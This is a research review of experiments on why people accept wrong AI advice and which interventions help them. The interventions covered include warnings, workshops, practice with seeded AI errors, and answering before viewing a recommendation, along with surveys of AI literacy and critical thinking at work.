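In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tried a more forceful instruction in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted 216 images, either abstract shapes that followed a hidden rule or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. They did this once alone and again on a later day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 80% of the time overall, but its accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45%, and finally returned to 90%.

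All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. A randomly chosen group also read that some of its errors would be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical instruction made almost no difference. The group that received it accepted 85.1% of right advice and 44.2% of wrong advice, while the other group accepted 85.9% and 46.0%. These rates give a d′ of 1.19 and 1.17 respectively. Peters and Scharlau also measured how much the advice changed people's accuracy compared with their first session. Right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Only one of the four experiments, a laboratory experiment with shapes, favoured the sceptical instruction.

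The instruction did not clearly change how much people said they trusted or distrusted the AI, so this result doesn't show that distrust is useless. The instruction may have been too mild, or too similar to what everyone had read. Reminding participants to use their intuitions about each image also gave them nothing new to look for, because they already had those intuitions.

The differences between individual participants are more informative about distrust itself, although they are only correlations. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (r = .38) and lost more from wrong advice (r = −.39), while those who reported more distrust gained less from right advice and lost less from wrong advice. We would expect this if trust mainly shifted people's response bias.

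### When people check more but choose no better

A warning could fail because people ignore it, or because they check and still miss the error. To tell which happened, researchers have to record what people check. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) did this in *Check the box!* with 93 participants, mostly psychology students. The participants acted as recruiters and chose the best five of ten job applicants, first for a marketing post and then for a post at a psychosocial facility. A dashboard, supposedly using AI, rated the applicants' suitability. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each post. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

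One group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it.

The warning about errors did lead people to check more. For the first post, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group without a warning. For the second, they spent about twice as long reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The reminder of legal responsibility had no significant effect.

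However, the extra checking did not significantly improve their choices. For the first post, the warned group picked on average 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, compared with 4.10 in the unwarned group. For the second, they picked 4.39, compared with 4.46. The task was so easy that there was little room to improve, which may have hidden a real benefit. Some of the extra checking was also of the chatbot conversations, which contained only answers to a personality questionnaire and could not have exposed the planted errors. Those errors were visible in the applicants' profiles. The warning told participants to check everything relevant, but not that the dashboard made mistakes about qualifications.

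The warned participants nevertheless rated their decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Overconfidence may not fully explain the difference. Two of the four questions were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so they may have scored higher partly because they truthfully reported checking more. Still, an employer who asked staff how well the warning had worked would probably get a more favourable answer than their choices justify.

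Across all participants, those who opened more pages of detailed information chose better applicants (r = .49 for the first post and .34 for the second). Kupfer and colleagues conclude that organisations should warn people about errors. But conscientious or capable participants may both check more and choose better. In the randomised comparison, which avoids this problem, checking increased but choices did not clearly improve.

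Kupfer and colleagues describe an older flight-simulation study in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify did better than people who were only prompted to verify. Explaining why people miss errors may therefore make a request to check more effective, at least in a cockpit.

### Lower trust in AI, but little less influence

*Inoculation* means warning people about misleading material before they see it and explaining how it might mislead them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discrediting AI as a source would make people less susceptible to a misleading article. Its two experiments included 1,223 American adults, far more people than the trials with pupils or student recruiters.

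Participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements on the subject and their trust in AI-generated information. Before the article, some read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and invent false information. In the second experiment, this passage was longer and warned specifically of invented statistics, quotations and experts, which the article contained.

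In both experiments, the passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. The first experiment found little sign of any effect on views. The second found a small, non-significant effect (d = 0.25, p = .071), so a modest benefit from the more specific passage remains possible. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which some participants in the first experiment saw after the article, had no significant effect on trust or views.

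In the second experiment, another group read a 77-word correction after the article. It explained that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction did significantly reduce the article's influence (d = 0.36, p = .008), though its effect was not significantly larger than the inoculation's. The views of participants who received both were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading article.

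Lower trust in AI may have had so little effect because participants were responding to the article's arguments and not to ChatGPT's reputation. The article was about as persuasive when participants believed that a human called Alex Kennedy had written it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants also knew too little economics to find the flaws. Even a reader who had learned that AI invents experts couldn't tell from the article alone whether a particular professor existed.

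Spearing and colleagues did not test how people treated accurate AI articles, so the loss of trust may have extended to those articles without their experiments detecting it. Their outcome measure was agreement with contested economic opinions, which people may hold for reasons unrelated to the article, so it is a less direct test than a question with a right answer.

More literacy need not change trust, either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the role of an LLM in training in an interactive tutorial. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy a little over half a standard deviation higher than a control group of 133 did. But a rating that appears to measure trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. The higher literacy ratings may also reflect confidence more than learning, since self-ratings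 barely correlate with tested knowledge.

### Specific warnings and cues in a single answer

A general warning gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another. To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a higher d′), they need a cue that is more common in the wrong ones.

Suppose 60% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right answers contain a visible sign of possible error. Someone who rejects every answer with that sign and accepts the rest will accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.5. If the sign appeared in 60% of both right and wrong answers, the same rule would give a d′ of zero, however carefully the person applied it.

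The text for the Estonian pupils described ChatGPT's weaknesses in detail, but little of this could help them decide which of its solutions to eight maths puzzles to accept. They read that ChatGPT sometimes fails at mathematical and logical reasoning, which was a reason to doubt all eight. This warning could have been useful to someone with a mixture of tasks, who might check the calculations and accept the translations. The pupils also read that ChatGPT's errors were unpredictable. Two tips were to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to ask for its reasoning, but the pupils could do neither with a screenshot.

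Some of the errors were nevertheless easy to spot. One puzzle involved four people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution said one of them was 6. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams. Of the 36 pupils, 21 accepted the first solution and 19 accepted the second. A short instruction to compare the numbers in the solution with those in the puzzle, and to look for impossible values, might have helped pupils catch both errors without making them doubt the correct solutions. It would have helped less with a third puzzle, where ChatGPT confused a fast clock with a slow one, because pupils had to follow the reasoning to notice the error.

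There is some direct evidence that specific warnings help. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran tests in three domains in 2023 and found that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. Chiang and Yin's text may have worked for a similar reason, if participants could recognise which cases were unlike the AI's training data. Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of warning promising but say the evidence is limited. Someone also has to find out where each system fails and update the warning when the system changes.

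Cues can also come with the answer itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones, according to the review by Blanchard and colleagues. Unlike a source, which makes an answer easier to check, an explanation may only make it more convincing. Another study in the review, by Steyvers and colleagues, found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the LLM's wording matched its actual confidence.

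Without such cues, closer reading may not help. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer. When the AI's answer came with no explanation or source, participants agreed with 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.3. Participants found the wrong answers more plausible, so an instruction to trust their own judgement could have made them less accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that this probably reflects their choice of difficult questions and isn't a general result.

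A useful cue can mislead people who rely on it too heavily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM, and judged whether the sources the LLM cited supported its answer.

| Physicians' view of the cited sources | Switched to right advice when wrong at first | Switched to wrong advice when right at first | d′ | c |
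|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supported the answer | 34% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| At least one supported it | 77% | 65% | 0.35 | −0.56 |

When physicians thought that a source supported the answer, they accepted far more advice of both kinds and were worse at telling the two apart. The sources may not have caused all of this, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its source supported it. But checking that a citation supports an answer will not catch every error, because the source may be wrong or concern a different kind of patient. A lesson on looking for sources would therefore also have to teach people that a supporting source doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

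## Courses, practice with errors and set checking procedures

Most of the tutorials and warnings that researchers have tested take a few minutes to read and involve no practice. A longer course might do more, and so might letting people encounter an AI's errors themselves. A third option is a fixed procedure that people can follow without knowing anything about AI, such as writing down their own answer before looking at the AI's.

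### A two-hour workshop for French pupils

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how LLMs generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and had a class discussion about common problems in LLM answers. Then they practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it or asked a further question if necessary. The test two days later used a kind of science problem that the practice had not included.

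In the test, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were underspecified, meaning that they left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. The pupils didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

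| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discrimination between the two kinds of prompt (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference was in follow-up questions. After starting with a poor prompt, trained pupils asked them about twice as often as untrained pupils (p < .001). A follow-up question lets a pupil act on a doubt without rejecting a good answer.

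It is less clear that the workshop made pupils better at recognising a poor prompt. They accepted significantly fewer underspecified prompts, but neither the difference in d′ (p = .150) nor the test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently (p = .228) was significant. Clerc and colleagues also report no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, which depends on discrimination (d′) as well as on the threshold (c) (β = e^(c × d′)). When d′ is small, β stays close to 1 almost wherever the threshold is. The acceptance rates in the table give a β of about 0.8 for both groups, but a c of −0.35 with the workshop and −0.62 without it, so the trained pupils probably became somewhat warier of prompts in general.

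A pupil who accepts a poor prompt may still notice that the answer is inadequate and fix the problem with a follow-up question, so accepting a prompt is also different from accepting a false answer. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are a closer measure of uncritical acceptance. Both groups judged answers to well-specified prompts more accurately than answers to underspecified ones, and this effect was larger among trained pupils (p = .012), which Clerc and colleagues interpret as more accurate judgement overall. However, they did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they used the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of each answer. They had checked beforehand that the underspecified prompts produced worse answers.

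The results could have other explanations. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the trained classes may already have been better at science. They also analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately, which overstates how certain a comparison of a few classes can be. About a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) missed the test. If they were less motivated than the others, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

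Before the test, the pupils filled in one questionnaire about generative AI, including how much they trusted it and how useful they found it, and another about their own thinking habits. Neither questionnaire predicted how they handled the chatbot, and the correlations with their final scores were .01 and .04. The workshop barely changed the pupils' answers to the AI questionnaire. A school that evaluated the workshop only by questionnaire would probably have concluded that it had almost no effect.

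### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

The physicians in the trial that Sánchez reviews had received ten times as much teaching as the French pupils, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The training had covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. A randomly chosen half of the physicians were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

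Flawed recommendations made physicians less accurate. Those who received them in three of six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Across all six cases, their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the physicians with flawed recommendations were still right in about 62% of the flawed cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

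The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that the problem persists after training, but not that the training had no effect. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, which makes it hard to say how much of the 14-point difference is automation bias. A physician who would miss a diagnosis alone but get it right with correct AI advice would score lower in the flawed-advice group just because the correct advice was missing, without having abandoned a right answer. The 14 points therefore combine the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice.

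In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) also trained all their participants. They gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Afterwards, 65 students were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the students had rated how strong the influence was, not whether it was good, so a student whose ranking the AI had made worse was correct to call it influential.

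### Practice with a system that fails

Research on industrial automation tests practice more directly, because it compares people who have experienced a system's failures with people who have only heard about them. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

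The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the researchers gave these students feedback on how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training.

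The groups were tiny, but the difference was large enough to be statistically significant (p < .01). It disappeared when the aid missed another fault a little later, which just 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked. They had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training.

In the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. The training made no difference here, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had practised with missed alarms watched the system more closely when the aid reported no problem, but did not check its diagnoses any more than the others. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms.

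So the students learned to distrust only one function of the aid. This is sensible if the other functions are reliable, but it means training has to include every important kind of failure. The same may hold for LLMs. A lawyer who has run into invented citations might from then on check that each cited case exists, but still accept an LLM's wrong description of a real case.

Manzey later co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that concluded training cannot prevent automation bias. His experiments suggest a more hopeful view, since practice changed what people checked. But checking was not always enough, because about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong.

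Failures also seem to affect people more strongly than good experience does. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this in *Misuse of automation*, where they varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed and whether the failure was the first or second they had seen. This makes practice with errors a powerful method, but such practice could also make people too suspicious.

This seems to have happened in an experiment by He, Bharos and Gadiraju (*To Err Is AI!*, 2024), which used an AI that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Some of the 234 participants practised "debugging" the AI on eight examples. For each one, they saw the AI's verdict and the words that had influenced it, decided whether the verdict was right, corrected the highlighted words, and then learned what they had missed. After this practice, people relied on the AI less but were no better at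 choosing when to rely on it, although the researchers had expected them to improve. The researchers suggest that participants underestimated the AI because they had seen its weaknesses early on.

The AI was wrong in four of the eight practice examples. Random guessing would be expected to do as well in a task with two possible answers, so participants may understandably have thought poorly of the AI. People who practise with an AI's errors learn how often it errs as well as how. A course that uses a high proportion of failures to save time may therefore lead people to underestimate the AI's accuracy, unless the teacher also tells them the true error rate.

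### Teaching people where an LLM fails

A teacher can describe the kinds of question an LLM tends to get wrong, instead of letting people discover its errors themselves. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated this with a method that searched for groups of questions on which an AI often failed, described each group in words, and taught users those descriptions. This improved people's accuracy when they had help from an image-recognition system, but not when they answered exam-style questions with help from the LLM GPT-3.5-turbo. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

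Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to judge whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the LLM's errors that fall within the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. A pattern such as "complex problem solving" may have high coverage but be too broad to use, because it also includes many questions that the LLM answers correctly. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the LLM gets at least a third of the questions within the pattern wrong.

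Such patterns do exist. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five that together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly could avoid at most about one in nine of GPT-4o's errors on those problems.

In an invented example, an LLM gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, and a user who has taken such a lesson rejects every answer that fits a pattern with 11% coverage and an error ratio of 0.5. The user rejects 11 errors and 22 right answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. The lesson therefore improves discrimination, but the user still accepts the other 89 errors. A user who checked the 33 answers that fit the pattern, instead of rejecting them, would also keep the 22 right ones.

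The automatic search was a bigger obstacle. Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could find patterns that the researchers already knew about. One method came close, but Mozannar and colleagues' method did not, so its users may have been learning inaccurate descriptions.

The original experiment may also have measured the wrong thing. It scored the combined accuracy of the person and the LLM, but a person can know that the LLM will probably fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. When the Estonian pupils in Puppart and Aru's trial rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer, they mostly chose another wrong one. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the LLM would get a question right. Teaching improved these predictions but not the combined accuracy. Better predictions show better judgement, but they help only someone who can solve the problem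 another way, ask a colleague or leave the question unanswered.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A person who reads the AI's answer first may never work out what they would have thought without it. The simplest remedy is to make people commit to their own answer beforehand. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that this pupil was not engaged.

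Yan had GPT-4 draft the recommendations and then edited them. Half matched the answers favoured by a panel of seven experts, and half contained a plausible error. One group recorded its own judgement before seeing the recommendation, while another saw the recommendation with the scenario. Both groups could revise their answers. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched the experts' choice.

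| Measure | Own judgement first (72 people) | Recommendation first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer after a good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right final answer after a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Final answer identical to the misleading recommendation | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.13 | −0.17 |

The last two rows are calculated from how often the final answer fully matched a good or a misleading recommendation. Judging first roughly doubled d′ and hardly changed agreement with good recommendations. Few of the lessons and warnings that researchers have tested had an effect this large, and judging first required no teaching about AI.

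A third group worked without AI. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who saw it before making their own judgment did worse than this group, while those who judged first did about as well as this group. Good recommendations helped both groups that used AI.

Answering first probably works by preserving what people already know, so it would do little for someone who knows nothing about the subject. A trainee who would have chosen the right plan anyway counts as agreeing with the good recommendation, so d′ here partly measures knowledge of teaching. For every 10 percentage points of accuracy on earlier scenarios without AI, trainees' odds of a right final answer rose by about half.

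Judging first might also make people stick to a wrong first answer. When recommendations were good, Yan observed a loss of 1 percentage point, which was not significant, but the uncertainty range allows for a loss of roughly 12 points. A loss on good recommendations would matter more if misleading ones were less common than in the experiment, where they made up half of the total. If only 10 in 100 recommendations were misleading, the procedure would prevent about 1.6 wrong answers at the observed rates and cause about 0.9. A true loss of 2 points on good recommendations would cancel the benefit. People also have to spend time answering every question themselves, which removes much of the reason for using an AI.

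Other research also suggests that order matters. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially when it came with an LLM's explanation. But seeing the AI's view first can still be better than having no AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

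Answering before seeing the AI's advice isn't always enough to protect people from its errors either. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* answered alone before they saw the LLM's advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the advice was wrong and they thought a cited source supported it, those who had first answered correctly usually gave up their answer. Ren's students also answered first, yet they accepted most of the chatbot's wrong recommendations unless they had to justify their answer and examine the chatbot's explanation. A procedure may therefore need to make people compare their answer with the AI's, as well as answer first.

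### Whether the effects last and carry over

A course is much more useful if people still apply what they learned months later, with different tasks and newer tools, but there is little evidence that they do. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing their pupils, longer than in most trials of short texts, and they say that retention remains to be tested. Bahner and colleagues tested their engineering students in the same session as the training.

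The evidence on transfer to new tasks is mixed. The French pupils had practised on other subjects and still asked more follow-up questions about science, so they seem to have carried over a general habit. The engineering students' vigilance about missed alarms did not carry over to wrong diagnoses, even though the same aid made both errors on the same day. This may be because the pupils learned to ask whether an answer met their goal, which applies to any answer, while the engineering students learned that one function was unreliable.

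Lessons about a particular model's weaknesses are likely to become outdated sooner. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o had different numbers of teachable failure patterns on the same maths problems, so a user who switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and kept following the old rules could reject many correct answers.

A procedure doesn't depend on facts that go out of date, but people have to keep following it. Yan's trainees had to answer first, because the experiment showed them the AI's recommendation only afterwards. An ordinary chatbot answers as soon as someone asks, so a busy user can easily skip that step. Yan invited the trainees back about two weeks later, but the follow-up scenarios didn't include AI. The follow-up can therefore measure whether the trainees' own teaching judgement had changed, but not whether they still resisted misleading advice or answered first when nobody made them.

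The engineering students improved rapidly after a single failure, which suggests that occasionally planting an error and telling people afterwards whether they caught it could be another way to maintain vigilance. It would take a long workplace trial to establish whether this keeps working, and whether staff check more carefully or merely trust the AI less.

### The EU's rule on AI literacy

The EU's AI Act assumes that measures of this kind are worthwhile, although it now requires less of companies than it did. The original rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 4*, told companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development of AI literacy", and companies no longer have to guarantee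 that any individual reaches a particular level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation's preamble still calls AI literacy crucial for informed decisions about AI, but it justifies the change as reducing the burden on companies, especially small ones, and does not discuss whether training changes what staff do. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that companies need no standard course or certificate, and recommends that they keep records and regularly evaluate whether their measures have met their objectives. An employer could therefore probably comply by giving staff a lecture, even if it did not make them better at catching errors.

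## Surveys of willingness to use AI and self-reported checking

An employer that wants to know whether AI training has changed what its staff do will probably survey them. Surveys can reach thousands of people and cover their everyday use of AI, which experiments with seeded errors leave out. But respondents can't report errors they never noticed, so surveys instead measure things related to uncritical acceptance, such as how willing people are to use AI or how often they say they check its output.

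### Tested literacy and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. In four polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

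The first of the seven studies compares countries. In the other six, participants took an AI literacy test with right answers, made up of either 25 questions that the researchers developed or 17 that Claude and ChatGPT wrote for them. Neither test has a question about LLMs inventing facts. The correlations below were converted from the reported test statistics, and a negative correlation means that lower literacy went with greater willingness to use AI.

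| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Correlation with literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four positive statements about AI products | −.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −.32 |
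| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The statements from Study 1 | −.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −.19 |

Among individuals, the link ranges from moderate to almost zero. In Study 4, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the test (4.6 more correct answers out of 25) rated their preference for AI about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, which was about AI products in general, the equivalent difference was less than a tenth of a point.

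The country comparison has the largest correlation but is the weakest evidence about individuals. Tully and colleagues measured each country's literacy with an index of AI "talent", based on data such as AI job titles, programming activity and online courses. They measured willingness with an Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Doubling a country's talent score was associated with about 6 percentage points less agreement that AI is, for example, useful or trustworthy, or under 4 points after adjusting for the country's level of development. A country can have many AI engineers while most of its residents know little about AI, and those residents may be the ones who are wary.

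### AI as magic, and the reversal in Study 7

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to the awe people feel when an AI does something that seems to need a human mind. Someone who doesn't know how an LLM can write a love poem without ever having been in love may find the poem magical, and so want to use the LLM more. Knowing that the LLM learned from patterns in text makes the poem less impressive. In Studies 4 and 5, people with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those who agreed more were more willing to use AI.

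In Study 4, this sense of magic statistically accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of the link, so most of the link has some other explanation. The researchers also tried to change how magical AI seemed by asking 1,032 people to think of AI-written music as either enchanting or efficient. They then asked how likely people would be to have an AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Literacy correlated with willingness at −.12 in the enchanting version and −.06 in the efficient one, a difference that was not significant.

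Study 7 gives stronger support because it randomly assigned 1,006 consumers to one of two sets of tasks. One group rated ten tasks that seem to need distinctly human attributes, such as writing an opinionated editorial or counselling dying patients. The other rated ten related tasks that need attributes people and AI share, such as checking a news outlet's sources or analysing medical test results. For the first set, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale with each extra right answer on the 17-question test. For the second, it rose by 0.08 points. A person one standard deviation higher in literacy would therefore rate AI about a third of a point lower for the first set and about a quarter of a point higher for the second.

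This reversal matters for uncritical acceptance because the people who knew more about AI were more willing to hand over work, such as source-checking and test results, in which an AI's answer can be plainly wrong.

Expecting more mistakes does not seem to explain why people with higher literacy preferred AI less for the human tasks. In Study 5, they rated AI as more capable (r = .15) and feared it less. In a follow-up to Study 6 with 203 people, literacy was unrelated to how capable people thought AI was, so the claim that less literate people want AI despite rating it less capable rests on Study 5.

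Careless answering could also produce some of this pattern. A participant who clicks at random scores badly on the test and gives ratings that average near the middle of the scale. Suppose attentive people average 13 out of 17 on the test and 2.5 out of 7 on preference for AI. If 3 in every 100 participants click at random, they could create a correlation of about −.15. If attentive people rated AI above the midpoint for the less human tasks, random clicking would instead push the correlation in the positive direction, as in Study 7.

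Most of the studies screened out people who failed a simple attention check, which removes some careless participants. Study 3 provides stronger evidence that careless answers don't explain the link between AI literacy and reported use. Its participants also took a general knowledge test, and random clicking would lower that score too. Adjusting for general knowledge, gender, and attitudes to technology and independence did not weaken the link, although a single short test can't fully account for careless answering.

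### Why willingness is not acceptance of errors

A person who uses AI more will encounter more errors, but may also catch a larger share of them. Suppose an AI gets one answer in ten wrong. Dina asks it 100 questions, checks every answer and catches 8 of the 10 errors. Ed asks 20 questions, checks nothing and accepts both errors. Each accepted two wrong answers, but that was 20% of the errors Dina encountered and all of Ed's. A survey of willingness to use AI would correctly rank Dina as more receptive, but a reader might wrongly conclude that she is less critical of its output.

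Study 2 comes closest to measuring uncritical acceptance. Students rated how they would use a chatbot for each assignment on a five-point scale, from not using it at all (1) to submitting its text as written (5). The fourth answer was to have it complete the assignment and then fact-check the result, so only the difference between the top two answers is about checking. Tully and colleagues analysed the average, which also rises when a student moves from avoiding the chatbot to asking it for ideas. They found that students with lower literacy were more likely to use it at all, so at least part of the difference in averages reflects use. The share of each group that would submit unchecked text would have been more informative.

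A marketer may reasonably care only about people's willingness to use AI, but an employer worried about errors needs to know what happens after someone decides to use it.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about this later stage in a survey of 319people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, recruited through the research platform Prolific. The participants described 936 real examples of their use, from drafting emails to preparing a leaflet for diabetic patients, and said whether they had thought critically in each. They reported doing so in 59% of the examples.

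For each example, participants also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows the change in reported critical thinking associated with a one-point rise in each rating, holding the others constant. The last column uses a worker with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking as the baseline.

| Confidence in | Coefficient (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | Chance of reporting critical thinking |
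|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42% |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 | 65% |
| One's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 66% |

The result for confidence in the AI is the strongest (p < .001), while the other two are only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .026 and .046). General trust in generative AI made no difference once the model included confidence in the AI on the particular task. So asking staff only how much they trust AI in general could miss what predicts their behaviour from one task to the next.

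*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) interprets these results to mean that confidence in one's own judgement supports evaluation, while confidence in the tool seems to replace it. That is plausible, but workers may also trust the AI most on tasks where it is reliable and less checking is sensible. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the AI's answers were right, so we cannot tell from their survey whether the workers' trust was justified.

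"Critical thinking" also covered much more than verification. Of the 319 participants, 114 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned checking the sources that the AI cited. Others described improving their prompt, or changing the tone of a text so that it sounded less like AI. A worker could therefore truthfully report critical thinking after editing only the style of a report, without noticing that one of its statistics was invented.

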